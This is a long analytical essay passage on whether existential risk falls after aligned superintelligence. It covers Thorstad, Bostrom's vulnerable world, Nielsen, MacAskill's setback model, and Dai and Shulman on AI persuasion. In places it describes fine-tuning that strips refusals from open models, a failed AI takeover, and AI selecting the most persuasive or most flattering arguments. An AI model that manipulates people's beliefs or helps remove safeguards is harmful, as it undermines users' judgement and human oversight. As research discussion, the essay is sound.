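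How soon superintelligence arrives still affects how long the dangerous period lasts. If it brings risk down to 0.01% per century, Thorstad's 10% cut in risk is worth 160 centuries when the drop comes after two centuries and 27 when it comes after ten. But an objection to how AI would become so capable cannot show that a capable, aligned AI would fail to keep people safe. To show that, Thorstad would need to argue that the AI could not control some danger, or that its control would not last.

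### Threats that keep arriving

*The discount rate is not zero*, the 2022 essay that prompted Shulman's seven reasons, accepts that the present may be unusually dangerous but argues more directly, for three reasons, that risk will not fall close to zero.

Old threats persist because an AI that is aligned at first may become misaligned later, or somebody may steal or alter it. People would have to guard it indefinitely, as they guard nuclear weapons. New threats also keep appearing. Several have emerged in the past hundred years, and the essay's author finds it hard to imagine many more centuries of technological progress without others. Meanwhile, dangerous tools get cheaper and easier to use, which also makes the old threats harder to guard against. The author's example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that has made engineered diseases easier to create.

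New technologies add a risk of roughly k × q per century, where k is the number of new technologies that could end civilisation and q is the chance that each one does. Five such technologies at 0.2% each would add about 1% per century. This risk falls close to zero only if dangerous inventions run out or people become extremely good at handling them. Superintelligence could raise k by speeding up invention, and lower q by finding the dangers before anyone builds the technology. It might also discover nearly everything, after which k would be close to zero. The essay omits this last possibility, although its argument depends on invention continuing indefinitely.

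The author thinks it unrealistic to suppose the present is more than ten times as dangerous as the long-run average, and settles on a long-run risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, or about 1% per century. If that rate applied from today, humanity would last another 10,000 years on average. If the first two centuries were riskier, the average would fall to 8,200 years, long enough for about a trillion more people to live.

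This estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the present is at most ten times as dangerous as the long-run average. If it were a thousand times as dangerous, the same method would give roughly 800,000 years. The author calls the risk estimates weak and says the essay aims to promote the method. The author also claims that any rate above zero has profound implications. But Shulman's rate is also above zero, and at one in a million per century, a civilisation would last 100 million years on average.

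### A constant rate needs an argument too

Thorstad's models take the level of risk as an input, so they cannot show that it will stay high. They show that anyone who believes in both high present risk and a vast future must also expect risk to fall, and his criticisms show that some popular reasons for expecting a fall are weak. This puts the burden of proof on people who expect the fall. Thorstad told Haimes that he thinks existential risk is much lower than people suppose, so he is not predicting centuries of high danger.

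The assumption that risk stays high also needs support. Ord's figures imply that existential risk is now more than a thousand times the natural level, and that it has therefore changed enormously within a century. Anyone who accepts those figures but expects risk to stay at its current level has to explain why it would stop changing. Rendall, who also doubts a fixed annual rate in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes Talbot Page's remark that with a danger that may not exist at all "there is only one 'trial'". For example, if the laws of nature make the disaster feared from an exotic physics experiment impossible, repeating the experiment every century adds no risk. Rendall also thinks a benign superintelligent singleton might remove the other risks permanently, though he accepts that the odds may be against it.

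The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell objects that it is not enough for Thorstad to call the time-of-perils hypothesis inconclusive, because even a 1% chance that it is true would still make the expected value of the future enormous. This is close to Shulman's argument from Weitzman. Thorstad had conceded in an earlier exchange that a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version would be enough on many assumptions. In a December 2025 essay, he replied that people cannot simply assign the hypothesis a probability of 1%. He argued that anyone can invent a "time of carols", in which everybody has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and that he would give that a probability below 10^(−100). Yetter-Chappell answered that the time of perils is far more credible than the time of carols.

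Yetter-Chappell seems right on this point. Nobody has proposed a way for the carols to come about, whereas Shulman and his co-authors describe a mechanism that could enforce a treaty for a very long time. Thorstad is right that a hypothesis made of several strong claims deserves a lower probability than any one of them, but these claims are connected. Suppose a steep fall in risk and a lasting one each have a 10% chance. If they were independent, the chance of both would be 1%. If the same AI-enforced order would produce both, the chance of both could be close to 10%.

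Rendall's last objection is that every existential catastrophe in the models is an extinction, whereas a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who might last a very long time even if civilisation collapsed. Thorstad says he made this simplification partly to keep the models manageable. It can also make the future look safer than it is, because a tyranny that kept everyone alive for a billion years would not count as a catastrophe in these models.

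## The case that war and cheap weapons would outlast alignment

War and cheap weapons are the clearest examples of dangers that aligned superintelligence might be unable to control, because the AI involved may be doing what its owners ask.

If two states claim the same stretch of the Moon and cannot trust each other's promises, the best advice an honest AI can give either one may still be to arm, and perhaps to attack before the other is ready.

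MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how rapid technological change could make such moments more common. A state that is about to perfect its missile defences will soon be able to attack without fearing retaliation, so its rival has a reason to strike now. A leading power that expects a competitor to overtake it has a reason to fight while it is still ahead. Automated industry could also build much larger arsenals. The destructive power of the world's explosives grew about ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a war with today's nuclear weapons would cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but they think such a winter would be much more likely if arsenals grew by further orders of magnitude.

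The same AI could also help the rivals agree on a treaty and enforce it, as Shulman expects. So war remains possible after alignment, though alignment does not make it likely, and a lot depends on whether the treaty comes before the crisis.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot uninvent a technology. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

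Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and only nine states now have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he would have had to tell other physicists why in order to persuade them to stop publishing. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but the unemployed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists in other countries would have made the discovery themselves.

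In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries after the first few cities were destroyed, and executed people who kept them. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any longer. The survivors remember how easy the bombs were to make, and the danger returns as soon as their descendants can make glass and electricity again.

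Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes. No mechanism reliably solves global problems when vital national interests are at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

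"Devastation" here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This can be much less severe than existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if civilisation always recovered. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

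Aligned superintelligence would end the semi-anarchic condition, in which preventive policing and global governance are weak, only if somebody used it for that purpose. It could make policing and treaties far more effective, but it could also give the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization if they could, much better help than they have now.

### What could make a world vulnerable

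"Easy nukes" is an example of Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that somebody is bound to cause it. Both the ease and the amount of damage matter. Most cities would probably survive if five people needed a year to build one small bomb. But if the same team could release a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

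Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. A police force that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss about eight. Civilisation could survive if each of those eight destroyed a city, but not if each could kill everyone.

Making people less murderous would not help much. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5–10%. Devastating civilisation might take one attacker or thousands, so halving the number of willing attackers prevents the disaster only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one.

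In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors with ordinary motives have good reasons to do something catastrophic. Bostrom's example is the "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, many of them on submarines, so neither side could expect to escape retaliation by striking first. If those forces had been easy to find and destroy, the side that attacked first might have suffered almost no damage, and mutual fear could have started a war that neither wanted. Conquest could also become profitable again, for example if automated manufacturing made raw materials more valuable. An obedient AI does little about this problem, because a first strike might be in the interests of the government it advises. Bostrom notes that the situation would be far less alarming if relations between the rivals were like those between Finland and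 Sweden.

A Type-2b vulnerability needs no powerful actor. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is so sensitive that ordinary emissions raise temperatures by 15 or 20°C. Each driver or farmer does little damage, but the combined damage ruins the planet. Bostrom suspects that half the world's population would take part in a harmful activity even if it saved each of them less than 1% of a year's income. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example that better fits an age of superintelligence. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the Earth receives from the sun, their heat alone would warm the planet by about 25°C. An AI that faithfully served each plant's owner would help that owner build another.

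Type-0 vulnerabilities are accidents. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment sets off a process that turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have concluded that the chance is negligible, but such calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, physicists expected an explosion of 4–8 megatons and got 15.

Superintelligence should help most with accidents, because they come from ignorance. It would help less if the people running a dangerous experiment were racing a rival. Bostrom imagines the leaders of the Manhattan Project learning that their first test had a 1% chance of ending all life, and that ten more years of study would settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Even if they had learned from better physics how large the risk was, they would still have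 had a reason to take it unless they reached an agreement with Germany.

A period of vulnerability begins with the dangerous discovery and ends when protection becomes affordable, or when civilisation declines too far to make the weapon. If no protection is possible, the vulnerability is permanent. Bostrom recommends developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones where possible, but he expects this mainly to buy time. His general remedy is far more intensive policing and stronger global governance.

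### Why a refusal may not be enough

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the scientist Michael Nielsen applies a similar argument to superintelligence. He observes that an entirely obedient system could do enormous damage on behalf of someone like Vladimir Putin or of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the end of the world in the 1990s. On this view, the main question is how much power a superintelligence confers, and whether a person or the machine uses that power matters less.

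Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that is easy to make and use and could end humanity. Nobody knows of one. If such recipes exist, Nielsen thinks a superintelligence might quickly find some that people would have taken centuries to find, if they found them at all. Bostrom's hypothesis is broader, as Nielsen acknowledges, because it also covers weapons only a rich state could afford.

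Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise. Its attacks killed dozens and harmed thousands, but fell far short of what its leaders wanted. Most groups with such aims have been even less competent, and Nielsen worries that superintelligence would give them the competence they lack.

Nielsen accepts that the usual answer, aligning an AI so that it refuses to help, may work for a particular system. He does not expect every system to refuse, because people disagree about which knowledge is too dangerous to share. Armed forces are unlikely to accept an AI that withholds information from them, and many open-source developers and believers in free inquiry will not want one either. Safeguards are also easy to remove. A research group that included the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available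 model much more willing to help with dangerous biology.

Nielsen thinks alignment is unstable because unrestricted systems will always be easier to build than restricted ones. An AI that understands the world well enough to cure diseases also understands a good deal about causing them, just as quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. In Nielsen's view, refusing dangerous requests is a less clear goal than understanding reality, which developers can test against the world, because refusal depends on a changing social agreement about what is dangerous.

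This is a strong argument against relying on refusals, but an aligned AI can do more than refuse. A cultist with an unrestricted system would still have to get past other people's systems, many of them looking for attacks. Developers could also give an AI a broader aim than obedience, such as not developing any technology faster than institutions can manage it. Nielsen thinks the best reply to his scenario is that people will control the necessary equipment and use the police, the intelligence services and superintelligence to stop attackers. He agrees that this would work for a while, but thinks it fails if a dangerous capability arrives suddenly. Even well-informed people can fail to foresee such a capability. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and held one of the highest military posts in the United States, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never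 go off.

Nielsen uses fire as a model of a recipe for ruin. One person can start a fire for nothing and cause millions or even billions of dollars of damage. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire. Nielsen takes this as a warning about what a weapon a few orders of magnitude worse would do. But the figures also show that a rich society can live with a cheap destructive technology for a very long time, as long as no single use of it can destroy the whole country.

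Rival powers are a separate problem. Unless one organisation dominates the rest, Nielsen expects several parties to build superintelligence and some of their aims to conflict, even if each system is aligned with its owner. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if one superintelligence does dominate, its alignment matters most. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only one part of making the world safe, and that companies will pay for plenty of alignment work anyway. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, his chief objection to the book, which warns about AI that escapes control, was later that even a controlled and compliant superintelligence would be extremely destabilising.

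### Going through the transition twice

Most of the disasters Bostrom and Nielsen describe would leave survivors. Thorstad's models omit such disasters, and people who care mainly about the very long term often treat them as much less important than extinction. MacAskill used to hold something close to this view. He thinks even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people, the chance of eventually regaining today's technology would be well over 95%.

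In December 2025 MacAskill posted a draft for comment that describes how a recoverable disaster could matter as much as an existential one. Suppose people build superintelligence and survive, and then a war or pandemic throws civilisation back by a century or more. Their descendants will eventually rebuild advanced AI and have to align it again, so a risk that was supposed to end with the transition to superintelligence can recur. MacAskill calls the extra existential risk from such setbacks "Sisyphus risk", after the Greek king who had to push a boulder uphill for ever.

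Let p be the probability of existential catastrophe during the first transition, and q the probability that a civilisation that survives it later suffers a catastrophic setback. If there is at most one setback, and the second transition is as dangerous as the first, the total risk is

P = p + (1 − p)qp

The second term is the chance of surviving the first transition, suffering a setback, and then failing the second transition. MacAskill takes p, the chance of failing a transition, from Ord's estimate of about 17% for this century, and assumes that q, the chance of a setback after surviving the first, is 10%. The second term is then 0.83 × 0.10 × 0.17, or about 1.4%, which raises the total from 17% to 18.4%.

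That is a small change overall, but it makes a large difference to some causes. Ord puts the direct existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1%. If there is a 5% chance that a nuclear war after AGI causes a setback, and the second transition carries a 10% risk, nuclear war contributes another 0.5%, making its total contribution six times the direct figure. On similar assumptions, a 10% chance that a pandemic causes a setback adds one percentage point to Ord's 3.3% for engineered diseases.

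Civilisation might also fall back more than once. If every transition has the same p and every success is followed by the same chance q of a setback, the eventual risk E satisfies

E = p + (1 − p)qE

because a civilisation that has suffered a setback is back where it started. Solving for E gives

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

The table shows the results when p is 17%.

| Chance of a setback after each success | Total risk with at most one setback | Total risk with repeated setbacks | Average number of transitions |
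|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.4% | 18.5% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 24.1% | 29.1% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 29.7% | 67.2% | 4.0 |

Allowing for more than one setback hardly changes the answer if setbacks are unlikely, but if they are very likely, civilisation keeps being set back until one of the transitions ends it. The model also assumes that civilisation can always recover, although each collapse might leave less coal, oil and easily mined metal for the next recovery.

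### What the rerun model says about priorities

MacAskill uses the formula to compare work that lowers p with work that lowers q. With p at 17% and q at 10%, lowering p by one percentage point reduces the eventual risk about six times as much as lowering q by one point, because p applies to every transition and q only adds extra transitions. Lowering q by a point would reduce the risk more only if q were above about 86%.

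One reader suggested comparing proportional cuts, because doubling safety research might remove a fraction of a risk rather than a fixed amount. This comparison widens the gap. At the same starting values, cutting p by a tenth does about eleven times as much good as cutting q by a tenth.

So the model supports spending more on preventing nuclear war and pandemics than their direct extinction risks would justify, particularly if setbacks are cheaper to prevent, but it does not support prioritizing setbacks over the first transition. MacAskill also suggests that donors keep some money to spend after the transition, and that someone store the most important knowledge about alignment on paper or microfilm in several places.

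The second transition could be safer or more dangerous than the first, since survivors might be more careful after a disaster, or they might have worse governments and a poorer planet. MacAskill expects a later society to do worse because he thinks present society is handling AI unusually well, though he calls that a low bar. If the first transition has a 5% risk and the second a 20% risk, a 10% chance of a setback adds about 1.9 percentage points to the total risk, nearly two-fifths of the original 5%.

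Another reader objected from the opposite direction, arguing that if the risk from alignment reflects our ignorance rather than chance, a civilisation that succeeds once will succeed again, so going back adds no risk from misaligned AI. This resembles Talbot Page's remark about dangers with only one trial.

MacAskill accepted the point. The truth may lie in between. Suppose the 17% is an average over two equally likely cases, one with a 34% risk in every transition and one with no risk at all. Surviving the first transition would make the safe case more likely, lowering the expected risk of the second to about 13.5% and the extra risk from 1.4 points to 1.1. MacAskill thinks pandemics are more a matter of chance than alignment is, so surviving them once is less reassuring.

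### Four routes to a setback

MacAskill's first route is an engineered pandemic. He expects even a very bad one to leave survivors, because isolated islanders, submarine crews and people with rare genetic resistance are hard to infect. AI could spread the ability to make such diseases before societies finish building defences against them.

Nuclear war could kill more than 90% of people and still spare parts of the Southern Hemisphere. MacAskill thinks such a war would be more dangerous after an arms race in which AI helped build much larger stockpiles.

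A failed AI takeover could also wreck civilisation if humans and aligned AIs defeated the misaligned ones only after nuclear strikes or the near-total destruction of the electricity grid. This scenario matters less if all powerful AI is aligned, but it remains possible if aligned and misaligned systems coexist.

In the last route, several narrow escapes frighten people into banning advanced AI, while birth rates continue to fall. Over centuries, industries close and skills disappear, until by 2400 only a few hundred million people remain and they can no longer make advanced computer chips. MacAskill calls this route more speculative. A commenter doubted that the population would keep shrinking, because groups that have many children would gradually replace the others.

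A more general objection is that advanced AI and robots would make civilisation more resilient. Robots do not catch diseases or depend on farms, and a few AI systems could hold the expertise of nearly every profession. One reader therefore thought 10% was too high a probability for a disease-caused setback, which would have to happen before robots became about as capable as people. This objection seems right about pandemics but is less reassuring about war, because an enemy can bomb power stations, chip factories and robots.

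### Whether survivors would know how to align AI

The argument also requires that survivors lose most of what their ancestors knew about alignment. If they still had a working aligned superintelligence, or clear instructions for making one, the second transition would be much safer than the first.

MacAskill expects most of this knowledge to disappear unless people make a special effort to preserve it. Nearly all of it is digital. Some solid-state drives may start to lose data after a few years without power, and hard drives often need expert repair after decades of disuse. A few archives should last for centuries, but reading them can require equipment that a ruined society would not have. Even if the files survived, people would need the right chips and software to run the old AI. Much of the practical skill is also unwritten and known only to a few researchers, most of whom would be dead.

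Several readers were more hopeful. Files are easy to copy, so the information can outlast any particular disk if people keep moving it to new ones. The main ideas behind modern AI might fit into a short book. Future historians and investors would have strong reasons to study a lost civilisation far more advanced than their own. For the first few decades, survivors might be able to ask a superintelligence on the remaining computers how to preserve the information. If the techniques for aligning AI resemble those for making it capable, people who rediscovered one set might well rediscover the other.

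In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, Cotton-Barratt suggests comparing what survivors forget about alignment with what they forget about building AI. He says it might be worse for them to forget everything about alignment but remember how to build powerful systems than to forget both. He then wonders whether forgetting both would be worse, since people who could build capable AI early would have more time to study how to align it.

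How far a disaster would set a civilisation back depends largely on when it happens. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe ways to preserve an institution, such as keeping many copies in many places and regularly correcting errors, and these would preserve an aligned AI equally well. A civilisation that had used these methods for a century would be hard to send back to the start, but a year after building its first superintelligence it might still have everything in a handful of data centres, which are likely targets in a war.

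### After AGI, or after stable aligned superintelligence?

MacAskill finds it plausible that several powers will control superintelligence while their relations remain poor. AI might then improve the detection of disease while also making biological weapons cheaper and crises unfold faster. A trusted AI might eventually have the power to override every government, but that may take a long time. Some people see little room for a setback after AGI, because they expect aligned superintelligence to prevent wars and pandemics and misaligned superintelligence to kill or disempower everyone. MacAskill thinks they assume too quick and complete a change. One commenter agreed with him but noted that he had not argued much for his view.

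The draft mostly discusses setbacks "after AGI", but it originally defined the end of the dangerous period as robust security, with stable aligned superintelligence and reasonably good global governance. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that this requires much more than AGI, and that the arguments for later catastrophes are much weaker once a civilisation has achieved it. MacAskill agreed that the definition was a mistake. He said the first transition should end when people have solved alignment even for superintelligence, which he expected to happen before governance was reasonably good. Cotton-Barratt saw no clear reason to expect that order.

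The estimate depends heavily on when the period it covers begins. If it begins when alignment is solved but rival powers still distrust each other, a 10% chance of a setback is at least arguable. If it begins once governance is also good, even 1% might be too high, and using 1% lowers the extra risk from 1.4 percentage points to 0.14. If it begins at AGI, before anyone has solved alignment, a setback may only interrupt the first transition, and the formula counts a success that has not yet happened.

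They also questioned whether a setback has to mean losing a century. Cotton-Barratt thought that losing even ten years might force people to repeat much of the dangerous period, and that smaller disasters are more likely. A forum member called OscarD replied that the number of years is not really the issue, and that a simple model could define a setback as any disaster that destroys every aligned superintelligence. This definition seems better for the present question. A war that wiped out fifty years of economic growth but left several aligned systems running would be terrible, but nobody would have to solve alignment again.

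### How long the danger would last

MacAskill describes the first few decades after AGI as a time when very large mistakes remain possible. OscarD thought a hundred years would probably be plenty of time to build good global governance and bring the risk of a setback close to zero. Nielsen gives no date and expects the danger to last until governance catches up with the power that superintelligence confers. Bostrom allows that the danger might never end if someone discovers a weapon with no affordable defence and the world remains semi-anarchic.

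The result depends heavily on how long the risk lasts. Suppose the 10% chance of a setback comes from thirty years of constant risk, or about 0.35% a year. If the same annual risk continued for three hundred years, the chance of a setback would be about 65%. With p still at 17%, the eventual risk of existential catastrophe would be 37% instead of 18.5%.

Rival states could shorten the period with an AI-enforced treaty of the kind Shulman describes. MacAskill adds that a world with fewer independent powers would probably have fewer such wars. Defences against engineered diseases would also be needed. The risk of having to repeat the transition could end sooner, once aligned AI ran in so many separate places, each with its own power supply and factories, that no war could destroy them all.

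## The case that persuasion and ideas would become the weapons

Even if a civilisation had sensors that caught engineered diseases early, and aligned AI running in too many places for any war to destroy it all, people would still decide what that AI should do. An attacker could therefore try to change those people's minds instead of attacking the machines. An AI that faithfully serves a government will help it break a treaty if the government comes to want that, and one that faithfully serves a population will help it lock in a cruel religion if enough people convert.

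Belief could also cause one of Bostrom's shrieks, if people came to value one narrow kind of pleasure and used obedient AI to make sure nobody ever wanted anything else.

Beliefs could go this badly wrong in at least four ways. Rivals might use loyal AI to manipulate each other's people. AI might corrupt its own users' values by giving them what they ask for. An ideology might win because it spreads well, whether or not it benefits anyone. Or a single message might harm any mind that receives it. Each depends on a different weakness in the minds affected.

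### Rivals with loyal AI

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, expects a world of many AIs, some of them aligned with different owners. Each owner then has a strong reason to use AI to change other people's values, even if the others lose more than the owner gains. A sect that wants everyone to share its faith would use AI to win converts, and a state with a claim on the Moon could use it to persuade its rival's voters that the Moon is not worth having.

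Dai thinks attackers would have the advantage because they can measure success. An AI learning to manipulate someone can check whether the target has accepted the new value or started doing things that help the attacker. Machine learning works best with a clear score like this. An AI learning to protect someone has no such score, because nobody knows how to separate manipulation from useful information. Both change minds, so an AI that blocked everything that changes minds would stop the person it protects from learning. Cutting off all contact with other people, any of whom might be repeating what an AI told them, would do the same harm.

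It is already fairly easy for an attacker to make AI more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which replies would move a person's opinion most. A chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. On openly available models, this increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. It made a small model roughly as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, a far larger commercial system.

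Defenders can also measure how accurate a statement is. In the same research, an AI fact-checker's ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, so a protective AI could learn to catch false statements. It would have more trouble with misleading arguments made of true statements. Dai's asymmetry therefore looks weaker for plain lies and strongest for moral and political persuasion, where there is often no fact to check.

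Dai sees another advantage for people with simple values. Someone who cares about only one thing can tell an AI exactly what to protect, while people who care about many things, and are unsure how they fit together, have to stay open to argument and are therefore harder to guard. This advantage might last even if rival AIs made peace. Dai thinks they might merge or find other ways to cooperate, but the terms would probably reflect their relative strength beforehand, which would already favour the people with simple values.

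Manipulation could cause a catastrophe only if people can be persuaded to change their minds about things that matter deeply to them, the change lasts until they act on it, and their own AI fails to undo it.

### AI that gives people what they ask for

Dai also worries that human values could fail even without an enemy attacking them. A machine-learning system can work well on inputs like those it learned from and fail badly on unfamiliar ones. It can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake. For example, changes to a photograph that are too faint for a person to notice can make a program misidentify what is in it. Dai suspects that human values have the same defect. Our moral judgement developed in a narrow range of situations, and its answers may be close to random outside that range.

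He imagines a computer game in which creatures that seem conscious have evolved by accident. Is it wrong to switch the game off? Does it matter if the player saves it first but never means to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in other copies elsewhere? Leaving the game on could also be a mistake, because it may use resources that could do more good. Aligned AI could present people with many such questions within a few years, and give them the power to act on whatever answer appealed to them.

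Ordinary helpfulness could make this worse. To find out what someone most wants, an AI searches through possibilities and keeps the ones that person likes best. Dai points out that this can amount to searching for adversarial examples. Suppose a person's opinion of a moral argument equals its real merit plus a random error drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. If the AI shows one argument chosen at random, the expected error is zero. If it writes 100 equally good arguments and shows the one the person will like best, the expected error is about 2.5 standard deviations. With a million arguments, it is about 4.9, because the person sees the most overrated of the million, even though the AI never tried to deceive them. If the arguments differ a lot in merit, the same search also finds better ones, so the outcome depends on whether merit or error varies more between arguments.

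This route to catastrophe requires that moral judgement be unreliable in very unfamiliar situations and that reflection fail to correct it. The second condition is more doubtful. An AI safety researcher answered Dai that people can reason explicitly and notice when their judgement may be unreliable, and that such reasoning has already worked in environments very unlike the one in which humans evolved. Dai agrees that intuition and reasoning check each other. But the check fails if both err in the same direction, or if people are confident enough in one to override the other, and he suggests Nazism and cults as cases in which mere humans overcame it. Another reader thought Dai had the danger backwards, because gut feeling is what leads people to object when a grand theory of society calls for killing a whole class of people.

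It is also unclear how human values could be mistaken if they are themselves the standard. The usual answer is that people's values are mistaken when they differ from what those same people would endorse after long, careful thought in good conditions. This explains what it means for values to be corrupted, but corruption can still be hard to detect, because a corrupted person may also feel sure that careful thought would vindicate them.

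Aligned AI could help people think more carefully, and would eventually do far more work on this problem than humans can. The risk is greatest in the years before then, when AI may be much better at inventing new temptations than at helping people decide whether to resist them.

### Ideologies that spread because they spread well

An ideology can also do well with nobody directing it. Let c be the number of people each believer tries to convince, and p the chance that each attempt succeeds. Each believer then produces, on average,

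R = c × p

new believers. If c is 10 and p is 8%, R is 0.8, and after twenty rounds each new group of converts is about 1% of the size of the original group. If AI raises p to 12%, R is 1.2, and the twentieth group is 38 times as large as the original, as long as there are enough people left to convert. The formula contains nothing about whether the belief is true or whether it is good for the believer.

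Shulman described to 80,000 Hours how AI could support such beliefs. People who promote a falsehood now have trouble finding experts to defend it. Very few scientists, for example, will argue that the Earth is only a few thousand years old. With unlimited AI labour, any small sect could have a deep, consistent and attractive body of scholarship.

Many people might ask for this, since people tend to choose news that favours their own side. Shulman doubts that anyone would buy a service that openly promised to lie to them, and observes that the Soviet Communist Party called its newspaper *Pravda* ("truth"). But a believer who noticed that honest AI tends to weaken people's faith might ask a companion AI to protect their own faith by managing their reading and friendships. Later technology might alter moods and commitments directly in the brain.

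Governments could use AI persuasion on whole populations, and then on their own officials. A ruling party might score its officials for loyalty and use AI to raise the scores. Officials who really believe the party line may score highest, so in Shulman's view future leaders would be people the system had driven partly mad. The Soviet Union collapsed because Gorbachev had reached the top even though he thought the system was terrible in many ways, and a loyalty programme like this would keep such people out. In Iran, Shulman suggests, ruling clerics might see that some AIs weaken faith and others strengthen it, choose the latter, and then compete to prove their own devotion.

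This scenario assumes fairly little about human psychology. People must prefer comfortable beliefs when being wrong doesn't hurt them personally, while reasoning well enough to keep the water running, and many people already do both. The harder requirement is scale, because an ideology threatens the whole future only if it captures a dominant power, or a state or group with a weapon that could end civilisation. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, pointed out that if extremists in a free society all adopted different views, plenty of disagreement would remain.

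### A message that harms any mind

The forum writer JordanStone (2026), in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, worries about memetic hazards in a civilisation spread over many stars. A memetic hazard is an idea or message that does great harm by spreading from mind to mind. JordanStone's example is "a joke so funny you die", or something similar that could topple civilisations or persuade them to abandon their moral goals. A radio signal could carry it at the speed of light, so distance would not protect anyone still listening. One remedy JordanStone considers is to stop groups of colonies from communicating at all.

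For a message to work as such a weapon, nearly all minds must share a flaw it can reach, and its victims must stay well enough to pass it on. A message that killed at once would reach only its first audience. Human brains share a basic design but differ in language and experience. Flashing lights can cause seizures, but only in a small minority of people. Digital minds might be more vulnerable, because copies of one AI would share every flaw, and an input designed to fool one neural network often fools others with a different design.

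JordanStone thinks people might never prove that memetic hazards do not exist, "maybe even with ASI". There are too many possible messages to test. A message of 1,000 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, can take 27^1000 forms, or about 10^1431, and each test would need a mind to try it on. A superintelligence would instead have to prove something general about how minds respond to messages. It might manage this for artificial minds designed to make such a proof possible, but human brains would be much harder.

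Nobody can rule out a fixed message that would persuade all minds, but that is only a weak reason to expect one. The little evidence available points slightly the other way. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. These models were more persuasive when they could respond to people, which a fixed message could not do.

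### Advisers who are hard to fool

Shulman's own best guess is much more hopeful. He expects AI to make public knowledge either much better or much worse, and thinks it will more likely be "hugely" better, with most people agreeing on factual questions that can be answered.

His example is again COVID-19. Local officials in China may have played down the first cases to protect their careers. If everyone knew that a particular AI was honest, an official could follow its advice without fear of blame, and leaders in Beijing could ask their own AI how a cover-up would hurt them. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control blocked other laboratories' tests while its own test was faulty and late. A president with a trusted adviser would have learned how many lives and votes were being lost to the delay. Honest forecasts would also protect politicians who made unpopular decisions, and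 embarrass those who ignored the forecasts and turned out to be wrong.

The advisers would not have to convince everyone. Leaders could use systems that their own allies had built or inspected. If even 5% of voters asked a trusted AI which party would leave them better off and followed its answer, they could decide many elections. Politicians would then gain more from governing well than from shifting blame.

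Trusting AI advice is the difficult part. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, the company that makes it, has good reason to doubt an answer that favours OpenAI. Shulman says society's ability to test such advice has to grow faster than AI propaganda does. He has less to offer against governments that want to deceive their own people. He suggests publicising how the resulting delusions develop, so that leaders can at least avoid falling for their own propaganda. He also suggests refusing to supply such regimes with powerful models, but openly available models make refusal much less effective.

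The proposal addresses lies about vaccines better than it addresses Dai's concern. An adviser can show that a factual claim is false, but even an honest adviser may be convinced by an extremely persuasive moral argument that is wrong.

### What happens when AI tries to change minds

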